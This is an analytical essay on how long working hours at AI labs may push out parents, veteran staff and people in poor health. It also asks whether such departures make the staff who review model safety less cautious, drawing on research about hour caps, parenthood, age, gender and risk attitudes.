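The best evidence on what happens when an employer shortens its hours comes from hospitals, because surveys and pay data can't show it. In 2003 the council that accredits training programmes for American doctors limited residents, who are qualified doctors training in a specialty, to 80 hours a week, averaged over four weeks. It also required a weekly day off and ten hours' rest between shifts, and banned shifts of more than 30 hours. The council was worried that tired residents were making mistakes. As Wasserman (2017) points out in *Hours Constraints, Occupational Choice, and Gender*, it was not trying to bring more women into surgery, so any later rise in their numbers is unlikely to reflect a trend that prompted the reform.

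The cap had its biggest impact in general surgery and the surgical subspecialties, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Shorter Workweek Could Help Close the Gender Wage Gap*. In a 1999 survey, second-year residents in general surgery averaged 106 hours a week, and those in neurological surgery 111. Residents in pathology worked about 57 hours and those in psychiatry 59, so the cap hardly affected them. Across all specialties, the average week fell by about four hours, from 64, and the share of residents working more than 80 hours dropped by over ten percentage points.

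Wasserman had records of 281,477 people who graduated from American medical schools between 1993 and 2010. For each year's graduates, she calculated what share of the women and what share of the men went into each of 20 specialties. She then checked whether the specialties with the longest hours before 2003 gained entrants afterwards relative to the others. This comparison cancels out anything that affected all specialties equally.

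Among women who graduated from 2006 to 2010, a specialty gained about 0.67% more entrants for every hour a week that its residents had worked before the cap. A specialty whose residents had worked ten hours a week longer than another's therefore gained nearly 7% more. The choices of women who graduated from 2003 to 2005 changed little, probably because students prepare for a specialty years in advance and many hospitals were slow to comply. Men's choices hardly changed.

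Wasserman estimates that cutting a specialty's week by four hours raises the share of women who enter it by 5 to 16%. The range is wide because she had figures on hours after the reform for only seven specialties. In general surgery, the absolute increase would be small. Before the cap, 3.3% of female graduates entered the specialty, so a four-hour cut would raise that to between 3.5 and 3.8%, compared with 8.2% of men.

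In the final version of the study, Wasserman attributes the increase in women entering long-hours specialties to the women's own choices rather than to hospitals becoming keener to hire them. To separate the two explanations, Wasserman looked at which specialties students were considering when they started medical school, before any hospital had decided whether to hire them. Women's interest in the long-hours specialties grew after the reform by at least as much as their entry into them.

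It is less certain that men were indifferent to the shorter hours. Their stated interest may also have risen a little, and the difference between the sexes on this measure was too small to rule out chance. Places were also scarce. In 2004 general surgery had 2,004 applicants for 1,044 positions, and by 2010 it had added only 33. Some men may have wanted to enter surgery because of the shorter hours but lost out to stronger candidates.

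The main result also has a statistical weakness. It rests on twenty specialties, which is few for this kind of analysis, and some were already gaining or losing popularity. When Wasserman allowed each specialty its own long-term trend, the estimate for women fell from 0.67 to 0.41 and she could no longer distinguish it from zero. That test is very demanding, because the trends absorb much of the change she was measuring. The result held up in most of her other checks, including leaving out each specialty in turn. It is reasonable to believe that the cap drew women into long-hours specialties, but the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

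Hours were not the only factor. Residents in obstetrics and gynaecology worked 91 hours a week before the reform, yet 8.6% of female graduates chose the specialty, compared with 2.9% of men. People will accept very long hours for work they strongly want to do, and some safety researchers at AI labs may well feel that way about their work. Who people expect to work with also matters. The gains were larger in programmes that already had more women among their senior doctors or residents, as Schneider's model would predict. Maternity leave policies and on-site childcare made little difference.

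The biggest gap in this evidence for the claim about AI labs is that Wasserman measured sex, not caregiving. She also linked female residents to birth records in California and Texas. After the reform, women in the affected specialties had more children during residency in California, but not in Texas. In both states, the women attracted by the shorter hours seemed less likely than others to have a child during residency. Some may have been planning families for later, and others may already have had children. The study doesn't show that shorter hours attracted people who were caring for children at the time.

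A later study, *The Long-term Impact of Work-hour Regulations on Physician Labor Supply* (2020), found that doctors who trained under the new rules went on to work about four hours a week less than they otherwise would have, and that women's hours responded more strongly. Shorter training weeks may have given the same people different habits, which would be a treatment effect, or the cap may also have let in people who had always wanted shorter weeks. If the cap did let in such people, the old hours had been screening for people who would work long hours later, as Landers and colleagues supposed law firms do.

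Many hospitals coped by introducing separate night shifts or hiring other medical staff to do some of the residents' work, so they made residents more replaceable once they had to. Research that Wasserman cites found that the shorter hours had little effect on the quality of training or on patients' health. This is some evidence that the longest hours had achieved little, though the benefit of better-rested doctors may have masked harm from more frequent handovers.

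The reform is especially relevant to AI labs because it changed hours within the range that journalists report there. Even a limit of 80 hours a week, which is still very long, changed who applied. But the reform covered every hospital at once. A single lab that capped its hours would face the problem in the rat-race model, and might attract some people mainly because they wanted to work less.

### Where AI labs differ from law firms and hospitals

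Lab staff often own shares in their employer, much as law partners own their firm, but researchers at a large lab have little financial reason to care whether a colleague goes home at five. If a colleague brings in $200,000 less, each partner in a firm of 20 equal partners loses $10,000, while each shareholder in a company with 5,000 equal shareholders loses $40. Pressure to work long hours at a large lab therefore has to come mainly from founders and managers, or from small teams whose members depend directly on one another's work.

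Shares can also make the prize very large. With the figures in the earlier example, if the prize were worth $1 million a year, the lab would have to require 145 hours a week, more than anyone can work, to deter people who prefer 45. Long hours would then no longer deter people who merely dislike them, but would still exclude people who can't work them, such as parents with no evening childcare. High pay could therefore make required hours exclude caregivers more disproportionately at a lab than at a law firm.

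A law firm can reject good people who want shorter weeks because law schools produce many more every year. Far fewer people can train a frontier model or judge whether one would help someone build a biological weapon. A lab that insisted on 80-hour weeks from such a person would risk losing them to a rival, so under the model, the scarcest experts should be able to negotiate the shortest weeks. In reports from the labs, however, the most sought-after researchers seem to work the longest hours. Competition between labs, the difficulty of sharing out the work and the researchers' own enthusiasm probably explain those hours better than a test of commitment does. The rat race is more likely to operate among junior staff, whom a lab can replace more easily and who still have to prove themselves.

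Hours are also most useful as a signal when managers have no better evidence to judge by, and managers at a lab can often judge a researcher's results directly. If a researcher finds a way to train a model with half the computing power, managers can recognize that achievement without knowing how late the researcher stayed in the office.

The results of safety review are much harder to judge. When a reviewer reports no serious problems, the model may be safe, or the reviewer may have been careless and missed a danger, and it could take the lab months to find out which. Managers who can't tell the difference may judge reviewers by how late they work. So managers could give hours more weight when judging safety reviewers than when judging the people who build the models, even if the builders work longer.

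## Why caregivers, senior staff and people in poor health leave

Someone who can work 70 hours a week when they join a lab may be unable or unwilling to do so three years later, because they have a child or a chronic illness, or own enough shares that they no longer need the job. Long hours could push people out in each case, but the evidence is much stronger for mothers than for anyone else.

### New parents in science and engineering

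The most useful figures on parents come from American science and engineering in general. In *The Changing Career Trajectories of New Parents in STEM* (2019), the sociologists Erin Cech and Mary Blair-Loy followed people who worked full-time in STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) in 2003 and had no children. According to Inside Higher Ed, they used a nationally representative survey to compare people who had a first child early in an eight-year period with those who stayed childless. Plant Services' *Why a career in STEM is especially difficult for parents* says the study included more than 4,000 people, while a UC San Diego research page gives 17,599, which may include people who already had children.

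*The Cultural and Social Challenge of Promoting the Professional Value of Motherhood* reports that 43% of mothers and 23% of fathers left full-time STEM work after their first child. Mothers also left sooner, with 42% gone within three years compared with 15% of fathers, according to Plant Services. At a steady rate, that is about 17% of the remaining mothers and 5% of the remaining fathers each year. These figures don't count engineers who moved to another full-time engineering job, so parents probably left individual employers faster than this.

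Parents who left were more likely than those without children to give family reasons for leaving. Few of these parents had returned by the time their children started school.

The study is good evidence that parenthood drives people out of technical work, but weaker evidence that long hours do. The 43% includes mothers who had worked ordinary weeks, and some of them would have left anyway, as some childless people did. "Family reasons" could mean a 70-hour week, expensive childcare or a partner's new job in another city. In UC San Diego's *STEM Career v. Parenting?*, Blair-Loy proposes well-paid part-time work with a route back to full-time, which assumes that shorter hours would have kept many of these parents.

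### Mothers who work 50 hours or more

The sociologist Youngjoo Cha tested the effect of hours more directly in *Overwork and the Persistence of Gender Segregation in Occupations* (2013). Cha used a national household survey that tracks the same people over time to check whether people who worked 50 hours or more a week were more likely to leave their occupation. In occupations where most workers are men, mothers who worked these hours were more likely to leave, but men and childless women who did so were not. These mothers were 52% more likely to leave than other women, and they were also more likely to stop working altogether.

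Only mothers left long-hours jobs more often, so the most likely explanation is that the hours conflicted with looking after children. If the jobs were simply worse, childless women and men should have left them more often too. *Occupational Inflexibility and Women's Employment*, a later study of working hours and mothers' jobs, also cites interview research in which inflexible hours created conflicts at home that eventually pushed mothers out of paid work.

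Still, these mothers were not randomly assigned to long or short weeks. Those who worked 50 hours may have had less flexible employers, or husbands who earned enough for them to quit. Cha's 50-hour threshold is also well below the hours that journalists report from AI labs. Longer hours should push out more mothers, but a mother who takes a job with 90-hour sprints has probably arranged more help than most.

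Some mothers respond to long hours by working harder. *Juggling acts*, from the Institute for Gender and the Economy, summarizes interviews with 64 university-educated mothers in South Korea, where very long hours are common. After parental leave, these women put more effort into their jobs. Mothers who had decided not to return could not have described this experience, so the interviews provide little evidence of how many leave. But they are a good reason not to assume that a woman who has a child will want to work less.

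### French-Owen's newborn

Calvin French-Owen had a newborn at home during OpenAI's Codex sprint. He worked until 11 or midnight, got up with the baby at 5:30 and left for the office again at 7. He called the sprint the "hardest I've worked in nearly a decade" but also one of the highlights of his career, according to Gizmodo's *An Engineer's Diary Reveals the Human Cost*.

A caregiver can get through a sprint and even enjoy it, but French-Owen could do so only because someone else looked after the baby for most of the day. A single parent, or someone whose partner worked the same hours, would have found that much harder to arrange. Such help at home may be why Cha found no effect of long hours on men. When a father works until midnight, the mother's career may suffer instead, and that would not appear in his employer's attrition figures.

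French-Owen left OpenAI soon after the sprint. *Here's What It's Like to Work at OpenAI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that he described no drama behind the decision and said he wanted a new beginning. There is no good reason to reject his explanation and blame the hours. But his case doesn't show that a parent can keep up that pace for years, because he didn't try to.

### How fast the mix changes

When caregivers leave faster than other staff, their share of the workforce falls more slowly than one might expect. Take the invented leaving rates used earlier, 20% a year for caregivers and 10% for everyone else, at a lab where 30% of the staff are caregivers. Write s for the caregivers' starting share, a for their yearly leaving rate and b for everyone else's. If the lab hires nobody, the caregivers' share after t years is:

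s(1 − a)ᵗ ÷ [s(1 − a)ᵗ + (1 − s)(1 − b)ᵗ]

If a lab starts with 300 caregivers and 700 other staff, and each year loses 20% of the caregivers and 10% of the others, about 154 caregivers and 510 others remain after three years. Caregivers' share of the staff has fallen by only seven percentage points, from 30% to 23%, although nearly half of them have left.

With hiring, the number of caregivers each year is the number who stayed plus the caregivers among the new hires. Over three years, that gives:

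| Hiring over three years | Staff at the end | Caregivers' share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 664 | 23% |
| Replaces everyone who leaves; 30% of hires are caregivers | 1,000 | 25% |
| Replaces everyone who leaves; 20% of hires are caregivers | 1,000 | 22% |
| Doubles its staff every year; 30% of hires are caregivers | 8,000 | 28% |

Fast growth again hides most of the change in the share of caregivers. But among people who have worked at the growing lab for all three years, caregivers still make up 23%, because new hires can't join that group. If those veterans are the ones who remember why the lab set its safety thresholds where it did, hiring more parents this year will not replace what the departed parents knew.

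The invented rates probably exaggerate the difference between caregivers and other staff. Cha's results suggest that long hours make mothers 52% more likely to leave and have no effect on fathers. If that holds at a lab where a tenth of the staff are mothers, a fifth are fathers and everyone except mothers leaves at 10% a year, the mothers' share would fall from 10% to 8.5% over three years with no hiring. The share of all caregivers would fall only from 30% to 29%, so the lab would become noticeably more male but have nearly the same proportion of parents.

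People also become parents while they work at a lab. If 5% of the other staff became parents each year, the caregivers' share in the original example would rise from 30% to 33% over three years without hiring, even though caregivers left twice as fast. A lab with a young workforce could therefore report a growing share of parents while driving many of them out. It would have to compare the leaving rates of caregivers and other staff to detect the problem.

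### Age, time at the company and wealth

"Senior" can mean old, long-serving or important, and people at AI labs are often senior in one sense but not the others. When French-Owen left OpenAI after about 13 months, the company had grown so fast that he was in the top 30% of staff by length of service (Willison, 2025). He was also experienced, having co-founded a company years earlier. But a recent graduate who joined in the same month would have served just as long, and could have known more about the company's past decisions than a newly hired professor twice their age.

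There is little direct evidence that long hours push out older staff. The best-known age norm is in China, where technology workers talk of a "curse of 35", the fear that employers will not hire them, or will push them out, once they reach that age. The 996 schedule used to be common at the same companies, according to Orosz's newsletter, The Pragmatic Engineer. The schedule may help explain the age norm if people in their late thirties can't keep up with it, but employers may also prefer younger staff because they cost less or object less. In that case, older workers lose their jobs whether or not they could have worked the hours, and the age norm is not evidence that they chose to leave.

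Wealth probably matters more than age in decisions to leave frontier labs. Someone with $20 million can quit without finding another job first, and people who have been at a successful lab for years are the most likely to have that much.

Companies try to keep such people with shares that vest, meaning that the employee comes to own them in stages. Under a common arrangement, nothing vests for the first twelve months, then a large portion vests at once (the "one-year cliff") and the rest vests monthly. Suppose an engineer has a grant worth $4.8 million over four years. Someone who leaves after eleven months gets none of it. Staying one more month brings $1.2 million, but each month after that brings only $100,000. The financial reason to endure hard conditions is therefore much weaker after the cliff. At Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company that launched in early 2025, many founding employees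 reached their cliffs in 2026 and began to consider other offers.

Vesting gives people less reason to stay the longer they have been at a company, unless they are given more shares. After one year, another month adds about 8% to what the engineer in this example already owns. After three years, it adds less than 3%. A rise in the share price doesn't change these percentages. If the shares become ten times as valuable, another month brings $1 million, but the engineer who has been there for three years already has $36 million. At that point, some people would rather have their evenings back than work 80-hour weeks for another million.

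Many wealthy staff keep working. Axios quotes Tara Shulman, a financial adviser to newly rich technology workers, who says that even clients with a lot of equity often worry that their success will not last. Some researchers also believe that AI will soon automate much of their own work. To them, a few years of very long hours look like a last chance to earn as much as they can while their skills are scarce, and leaving now to rest would be irrational.

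Senior people who leave often take jobs that are no easier. Axios reports that Google lost two prominent researchers to rivals in the summer of 2026. Noam Shazeer went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shares a Nobel Prize in Chemistry, went to Anthropic. *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (Fortune, 2026) reports that six of xAI's twelve founders had left by February 2026. One had joined OpenAI and another had started a venture capital firm. These destinations suggest a variety of motives, not just the hours, even though Musk likes "hardcore" work.

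People who leave to start companies are even less likely to be looking for a rest, since founders rarely work short weeks. Mustafa Suleyman, who helped found DeepMind in 2010, left Google in 2022 and co-founded Inflection AI. David Silver, who led DeepMind's research on game-playing systems such as AlphaGo, spent more than a decade there before leaving to found Ineffable Intelligence. People who leave to found companies take as much knowledge with them as people who leave exhausted, but shorter hours probably would not have kept them.

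### Illnesses that nobody blames on work

Several executives at AI companies have stepped back for health reasons since 2025, but not all of these cases can be attributed to long hours. Kate Rouch, OpenAI's chief marketing officer, gave up the role in April 2026 to recover from cancer, according to Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026). No one, including Rouch, has attributed the cancer to work. Tom Siebel, who founded the software company C3.ai, resigned as chief executive in 2025 because an autoimmune disease had damaged his sight. ITHome's *AI竞赛背后，从业者健康成为新代价* (2026) reports that he took the job back in May 2026.

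Two other cases are less clear, because the people involved say that work aggravated an illness it had not caused. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's product and business operations, took medical leave in April 2026 after a relapse of postural orthostatic tachycardia syndrome, a chronic condition that can cause palpitations, dizziness and fainting. Simo told staff that she had put off medical tests and new treatments throughout her time at OpenAI to avoid missing a day of work, and had "pushed a little too far". TheWrap's *OpenAI's Fidji Simo Steps Down While Battling Chronic Illness* reports that she moved to a part-time advisory role three months later. She had lived with the illness for seven years, so her work at OpenAI did not cause it, but a job that left time for medical appointments might have let her stay longer.

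Greg Yang, one of the xAI founders who left, had Lyme disease. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Co-Founder Yang Leaves Musk's Startup After Lyme Diagnosis* (2026) reports that Yang believes he caught it long ago and noticed the symptoms only after he pushed himself hard "building xAI" and weakened his immune system. He may be right, but a patient can't easily know what triggered their symptoms.

Research on larger groups links long hours to serious disease. AEI's *When human fatigue becomes AI's weakest link* cites a meta-analysis of 37 studies, which found that people who work more than 55 hours a week have a 35% higher risk of stroke and a 17% higher risk of heart attack. Both risks are small to begin with. Among 1,000 people who would otherwise have one stroke a year, a 35% increase means roughly one extra stroke every three years. Strokes could therefore explain very little of a lab's attrition.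 If long hours make many people leave for health reasons, exhaustion and more ordinary illness must account for most of those departures.

### Weng's departure from Thinking Machines

Lilian Weng has given the clearest account by a senior AI researcher of leaving because of workload. She built OpenAI's Safety Systems team from nothing to more than 80 people, left in late 2024, and then co-founded Thinking Machines. On 27 July 2026 she published a letter to her colleagues there announcing her resignation. She had been ill more often in the previous seven months than at any other time in her life, although she named no diagnosis. She wrote that "consistent stress and workload" had taken her "beyond what my health can sustain physically" (Constantin, 2026, *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days*).

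The letter also explains why time off didn't solve the problem. Huxiu's *翁荔因健康问题离职Thinking Machines Lab后次日重返OpenAI* (2026) gives the fullest account. Weng took sick leave while the company was rushing to release its first model, Inkling, but felt guilty about resting while everyone else worked. She considered a smaller role with less pressure but decided it wouldn't suit her, because she felt she was doing a job badly whenever she couldn't give it everything. Nobody had to order her to work long hours, so a lab could offer someone like her the part-time job that Blair-Loy recommends and still lose her.

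Within two days of the letter, OpenAI confirmed that Weng was returning to lead a team whose work would include recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. This looks odd for someone who had just left a job because of her health, and a sceptic might suspect that she had the better offer before she left. Axios' *AI startup founders are in flux* (2026) presents the move as a matter of loyalty, arguing that AI founders give up more readily than earlier generations did. It suggests that investors impose stricter terms to retain them.

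The letter makes the health explanation more believable. Weng wrote that she still loved AI research and wanted a job with a clearer scope and a more predictable environment, and that she did not want to be a co-founder again. A co-founder has to worry about hiring, money and strategy as well as research, whereas a team leader at a large company can leave most of that to others. Her hours at OpenAI aren't known, so it is unclear whether the new job is easier on her. She may have been both ill and glad of the offer.

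Weng's reason for leaving made little practical difference to Thinking Machines, which had now lost four of its six co-founders. Her safety experience stayed in the industry, because she went back to OpenAI, where she had gained most of it. But she returned to lead research on making AI more capable, so OpenAI's safety reviewers may not benefit much unless the company also asks her to advise them.

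### Strain among the people who test models

Reports of strain extend beyond founders and executives. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that several employees of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had taken leave or sought professional counselling for mental distress. Four people familiar with the matter gave the newspaper two explanations: the intense testing before each new model came out, and how quickly the technology was spreading and improving. *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가* (이, 2026), an article in the Korean newspaper ETNews that summarizes the report, also describes anxiety and burnout among people who develop AI models.

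This is the health evidence most relevant to the claim about safety review, because these people test models for a living, but it is still limited. "Several" employees could mean three or thirty, and someone who takes leave may well come back. The institute is also not a lab, and its staff don't stand to make a fortune from shares, so they have one less reason to stay in an exhausting job.

However, the institute can't fully control its pace, because testing a model before release means working to the developer's timetable. A lab that rushes a launch can therefore create long hours for testers it doesn't employ. Delaying the launch by a few weeks would relieve that pressure, but it would do much less for a tester who lies awake worrying about what the model can do.

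## Whether the staff who remain take more risk

If long hours drive parents and veterans out of a lab, the remaining staff will take more risks only if those who left were more cautious about the kind of risk a lab creates. Economists and psychologists have measured attitudes to risk in household surveys, laboratory games and bank boardrooms. None of the studies below covered AI researchers, so their results apply to labs only by analogy.

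### Risks to oneself, risks to others and beliefs about risk

People can look reckless for different reasons. Someone who puts all their savings into a start-up risks their own money, while a drunk driver also risks other people's lives. Someone who releases a model they believe is harmless may not think they are taking a risk. A safety review depends mostly on how willing reviewers are to endanger others and how dangerous they believe a model is. Few of the people a biological weapon would kill work at the lab whose model helped someone build it, so a reviewer's attitude to their own savings may reveal little about what they would approve.

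Weber, Blais and Betz (2002), in *A Domain-specific Risk-attitude Scale*, use a simple formula to separate beliefs about a risk from attitudes to it:

preference = a × expected benefit + b × perceived risk + c

Here a and b are the weights that a person gives to benefit and risk, and c is a constant. For someone who dislikes risk, b is negative.

In an invented example, two reviewers both have a = 1, b = −1 and c = 0, and both rate the benefit of releasing a model at 6. The first rates the risk at 4, so their preference is 6 − 4 = +2 and they favour release. The second rates the risk at 8, so their preference is 6 − 8 = −2 and they oppose it. They have the same attitude to risk, and a better test might bring them to agree. Now suppose both rate the risk at 4, but the second reviewer has b = −2. That reviewer's preference is still −2, but no test will resolve the disagreement, because they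 already agree on how large the risk is.

Weber and colleagues asked 560 American undergraduates how likely they were to do 101 risky things, such as bungee jumping or cheating in an exam, and how risky each one seemed. The students' willingness to take risks fell into six areas: gambling, investment, health and safety, recreation, ethics, and social life. The average correlation between areas was only 0.23, so someone one standard deviation more cautious than average in one area would, on average, be only 0.23 standard deviations more cautious in another. The correlations were higher, at about 0.44, when the researchers averaged each student's answers by topic, but that still leaves many people who are careful with money and not with physical risks such as mountain climbing.

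The students' beliefs explained much of this. They were bolder in some areas than in others mostly because they saw less risk or more benefit there, not because they minded risk less. Weber and colleagues cite earlier business research that fits this pattern. Entrepreneurs liked risk no more than other managers did, but they were too optimistic about how much of it they faced. Managers also tended to see a danger as smaller when they thought they could control it. Engineers who have built a model's safeguards could easily make the same mistake. A lab full of such people might release dangerous models even if none of them were willing to accept a serious danger to the public.

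The scale has no separate score for willingness to endanger others. It includes drink-driving, but the students' answers about it correlated more closely with their answers on smoking and seat belts than with those on cheating. They seem to have treated it largely as a question of health.

It does measure social risks, such as speaking one's mind about an unpopular issue. A reviewer who objects to a launch takes this kind of risk, because the objection may annoy colleagues and bosses. A good reviewer therefore has to be cautious about the model but fairly willing to voice disagreement, since someone who is cautious about everything may spot the danger and keep quiet.

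### Age

*Risk Attitudes Across the Life Course* (Dohmen, Falk and colleagues, 2015) provides the best evidence on age and risk-taking. It uses two large surveys that question the same people repeatedly. In the German survey, people rate their general willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. In the Dutch survey, they say how far they agree with six statements about money, such as "I want to be certain that my investments are safe".

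The effect of age on risk-taking is hard to separate from the effects of birth year and survey year. Anyone who was 40 in 2010 was born in 1970, so researchers can't compare people of different ages while holding both years fixed. An older person might be more cautious because of age, because of growing up in harder times, or because the survey took place during a recession. Dohmen and colleagues assumed that attitudes change from one survey year to the next mainly because of the economy, so they replaced the survey year with the rate of economic growth and could then estimate the effects of age and birth year separately.

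The researchers found that willingness to take risks falls steadily until about age 65, by roughly 0.023 standard deviations a year. Over ten years, the decline is about 0.23 standard deviations, or about half the difference between men and women in the same surveys. When they looked only at changes within the same individuals, the decline was similar in Germany and smaller in the Netherlands.

Older people seem to dislike risk more even when they know exactly how large it is. In a separate experiment, a representative group of Germans chose between lotteries for real money, with the odds stated, and the age pattern was similar. Beliefs about danger therefore probably don't explain why willingness to take risks declines with age.

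The effect on behaviour is modest, however. The researchers calculate that if a population became ten years older, the change in attitudes would cut the share of people who invest in stocks from 34.1% to 33.4%.

If long hours lowered a lab's average age from 36 to 33, these figures suggest the average staff member would be about 0.07 standard deviations more willing to take risks. The results concern age, not length of service, so they give no reason to think a 28-year-old with four years at a lab is especially cautious.

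### Parenthood

*Parenthood and Risk Preferences* (Görlitz and Tamm, 2015) used the same German survey to study 1,243 people who had their first child between 2004 and 2012. It compared each person's answers across years, so lasting differences between people who have children and people who don't could not distort the result.

New parents became less willing to take risks. In the first year after the birth, women's willingness was 0.60 points lower on the scale from 0 to 10, more than a quarter of a standard deviation. Men's fell most when the child was one year old, by 0.42 points, about a fifth of a standard deviation. The difference between mothers and fathers could be due to chance. A second child had no detectable effect.

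The change began about two years before the birth and later faded. It was no longer clearly different from zero among fathers once the child was about five, but lasted among mothers until the child was about twelve. A lab therefore probably loses some caution when parents of toddlers leave, but may lose none when parents of teenagers do. People who will have their first child within about two years are also somewhat more cautious, though the lab would count them as childless.

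A person's caution changes over the course of parenthood, so some of the caution a lab loses when a new mother leaves would have faded even if she had stayed. This matters little for a release decision this year, but it means a lab can't treat parents as permanently careful employees.

The change may not affect what people do at work, either. *Parenthood, risk attitudes and risky behavior* (Görlitz and Tamm, 2020), a later version of the study, found that parenthood did not affect risky behaviour in the labour market. If new parents take as many risks with their own careers as before, we can't be confident that they would be stricter about an AI model's safety. Parents might worry more about a catastrophe that their children would live to see, but the survey had no questions about that.

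### Gender

Long hours push out mothers more clearly than any other group, so a lab with very long hours may become more male. Many economists would expect the remaining staff to take more risk as a result. In an influential 2009 review, Rachel Croson and Uri Gneezy concluded that women are "indeed more risk averse than men".

The economist Julie Nelson doubted that the evidence supported so general a statement. Nelson (2012), in *Are Women Really More Risk-Averse than Men?*, went back to the published studies and calculated how large the differences were. The usual measure is Cohen's d, the gap between the two averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups:

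d = (men's average − women's average) ÷ standard deviation

Men's and women's average heights differ by about 2.6 standard deviations, a measure called d, so men are rarely shorter than the average woman. When d is 0.35 for caution, 36% of men are more cautious than the average woman. In 24 articles on attitudes to risk, d exceeded 0.5 in only six, and four included results in which women took more risk than men. Nelson also calculated what percentage of men and women could be paired with someone of the other sex who had behaved identically. It was at least 80% in most of the studies for which she could calculate it.

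*A Reconsideration of Gender Differences in Risk Attitudes* (Filippin and Crosetto, 2016) found that the size of the gap in risk-taking between men and women depends heavily on how researchers measure it. The paper combined the original data from 54 studies, with about 7,000 participants, that had used the most popular laboratory test. The test offers ten choices between a safer lottery, which pays $2 or $1.60, and a riskier one, which pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize rises with each choice, and more cautious people switch to the riskier lottery later. Fewer than a tenth of the studies showed a significant difference between men and women. In the combined data, women were more cautious by a sixth of a standard deviation, less than a third of the gap that two other common tests produce.

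Those two tests include a riskless option, such as keeping the money, and the popular test doesn't. Filippin and Crosetto suspect that this is one reason for the difference, but they could not prove it. If they are right, the gap at a lab might depend on whether people think they have a riskless option. Delaying a model is one for a reviewer who thinks delay is perfectly safe, but not for a reviewer who thinks it would put a less careful rival ahead.

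Even on the larger estimates, gender is a poor predictor of any one person's attitude to risk. According to IZA World of Labor's *Gender differences in risk attitudes*, the results economists usually cite imply about a 60% chance that a randomly chosen woman is more cautious than a randomly chosen man, compared with 50% if there were no gender difference.

The gap also varies with the kind of risk. Among the students Weber and colleagues surveyed, women were more cautious than men about money, health, recreation and ethics. But they were at least as willing as men to take social risks, and slightly more willing in a later sample. If that holds at labs, a review team that loses women could lose some of the people most willing to say a launch should wait.

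### Executives at German banks

Bank executives take risks mostly with other people's money, which makes them more like a lab's leaders than survey respondents are. Berger, Kick and Schaeck studied almost every bank in Germany from 1994 to 2010 in *Executive board composition and bank risk taking* (2012). They measured each bank's risk by weighting its assets according to how dangerous regulators consider them, then dividing by total assets. The average was about 60%.

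The researchers looked only at what happened after an executive reached retirement age and a successor took over. They compared these banks with similar ones whose boards had not changed. Simply comparing banks with young and old boards would prove little, because shareholders who want more risk may also appoint younger executives.

When a board's average age fell by about five years, the bank's risk measure rose by 2.66 percentage points, or about 4% of its usual level. These boards had three members on average, so such a fall means the new executive was about 15 years younger than the one who retired.

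Boards that gained women also took more risk, contrary to what the laboratory research would suggest. But the effect was tiny, with the risk measure rising by 0.15 points when the share of women rose by 13 percentage points. The result was also only weakly significant and based on 28 observations, compared with 855 for age. The new women had spent far less time as executives than the people already on the boards, and Berger and colleagues think this inexperience, rather than a taste for risk, may explain the result.

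The same could be true of the younger executives. The researchers attribute the age effect to a greater appetite for risk, but they note that age and work experience are closely linked. A 45-year-old who replaces a 60-year-old may be bolder, or may never have seen a large borrower go bankrupt. If inexperience is the better explanation, the study is stronger evidence that departures erase useful knowledge than that the people who remain are more willing to take risks.

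### What departures do to average caution

We can use these studies to estimate roughly how much caution a lab could lose when caregivers leave. Suppose caregivers are on average 0.2 standard deviations more cautious than their colleagues. That is about right for parents of small children and probably too high for parents of teenagers. In the earlier example of a lab that hired nobody, caregivers fell from 30% to 23% of staff in three years. Average caution would then fall by 0.07 × 0.2, or 0.014 standard deviations.

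This is a very small change. By Dohmen and colleagues' estimate, people become that much more cautious as they get seven months older. Nobody joined this lab, so everyone still there is three years older, which would make them about 0.07 standard deviations more cautious. That is about five times as much caution as the lab lost when the caregivers left.

Now suppose that caution itself makes people leave. If caution follows a normal distribution, the most cautious third of the staff are on average 1.09 standard deviations above the mean, and everyone else is 0.55 below it. Let 20% of the cautious third leave each year, and 10% of the others. After three years without hiring, 51% of the cautious group remain, compared with 73% of the rest, so the cautious group has shrunk from 33% to 26% of the staff. Average caution has changed by

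0.26 × 1.09 − 0.74 × 0.55 ≈ −0.12

standard deviations. If the lab replaced everyone who left with people of ordinary caution, the fall would be about 0.09.

The leaving rates are the same in both examples, but average caution falls more than eight times as far in the second, because being a caregiver is only weakly related to being cautious. If caregivers are on average 0.2 standard deviations more cautious than their colleagues, a randomly chosen caregiver is more cautious than a randomly chosen colleague only about 56% of the time.

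Even good evidence that parents are leaving a lab can't establish that the lab is becoming reckless. That would take evidence that cautious people leave faster than bold people of the same age and family situation. Long hours might make people who are careful about their health leave faster, since they may resign before they become ill. But caution about health is only loosely related to caution about other things. With a correlation of 0.23 between the two, a fall of 0.12 standard deviations in the staff's average caution about health would mean a fall of about 0.03 standard deviations in their average caution about other things.

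The differences between staff inside a lab may also be smaller than those in the surveys. A parent who accepts a job with 90-hour sprints while raising a baby is probably more willing to take risks than the average German parent, and may be no more cautious than colleagues without children.

### When only a few people sign off

The average caution of a lab's staff may matter less than the caution of the few people who judge whether a model is safe to release. Suppose a lab picks five reviewers at random from its staff, once before and once after the three years in which the most cautious third left at twice the rate of the others.

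| Members from the most cautious third | Before | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of the five | 87% | 78% |
| At least three of the five | 21% | 11% |

How much a small change in the average matters depends on the voting rule. If one firm objection can stop a launch, the departures make only a modest difference, because most groups still include someone very cautious. If stopping a launch takes a majority, the departures cut the chance that very cautious people form one by almost half.

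Labs don't choose their reviewers at random, and a single appointment can easily outweigh the effect of all other staff changes. If a group of five loses a member who is one standard deviation more cautious than average, and an average person takes the seat, the group's average caution falls by 0.2 standard deviations. That is about 14 times the effect of losing all the caregivers in the first example. Discussion may reduce the change, since research that Berger and colleagues cite found that groups placed less risky bets than individuals did.

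At both OpenAI and Anthropic, executives have the final say on launches. Long hours seem unlikely to cause quick turnover among them, because people who reach the top of a lab have usually tolerated its hours for years. If those few people are determined to launch, a more cautious workforce may not stop them.

Still, executives depend on what other people tell them. A tester decides whether an odd result deserves another week of work, and whoever drafts the report decides whether to mention it in the summary or deep in the report. Dozens of people make such choices before executives approve a model. If most of them are slightly less careful than their predecessors, the executives may receive a reassuring report and approve a model they would have held back if they had known more. A drop in average caution would do the most harm through these choices, even if nobody knowingly accepted a danger.

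### Whether long hours keep the people most committed to safety

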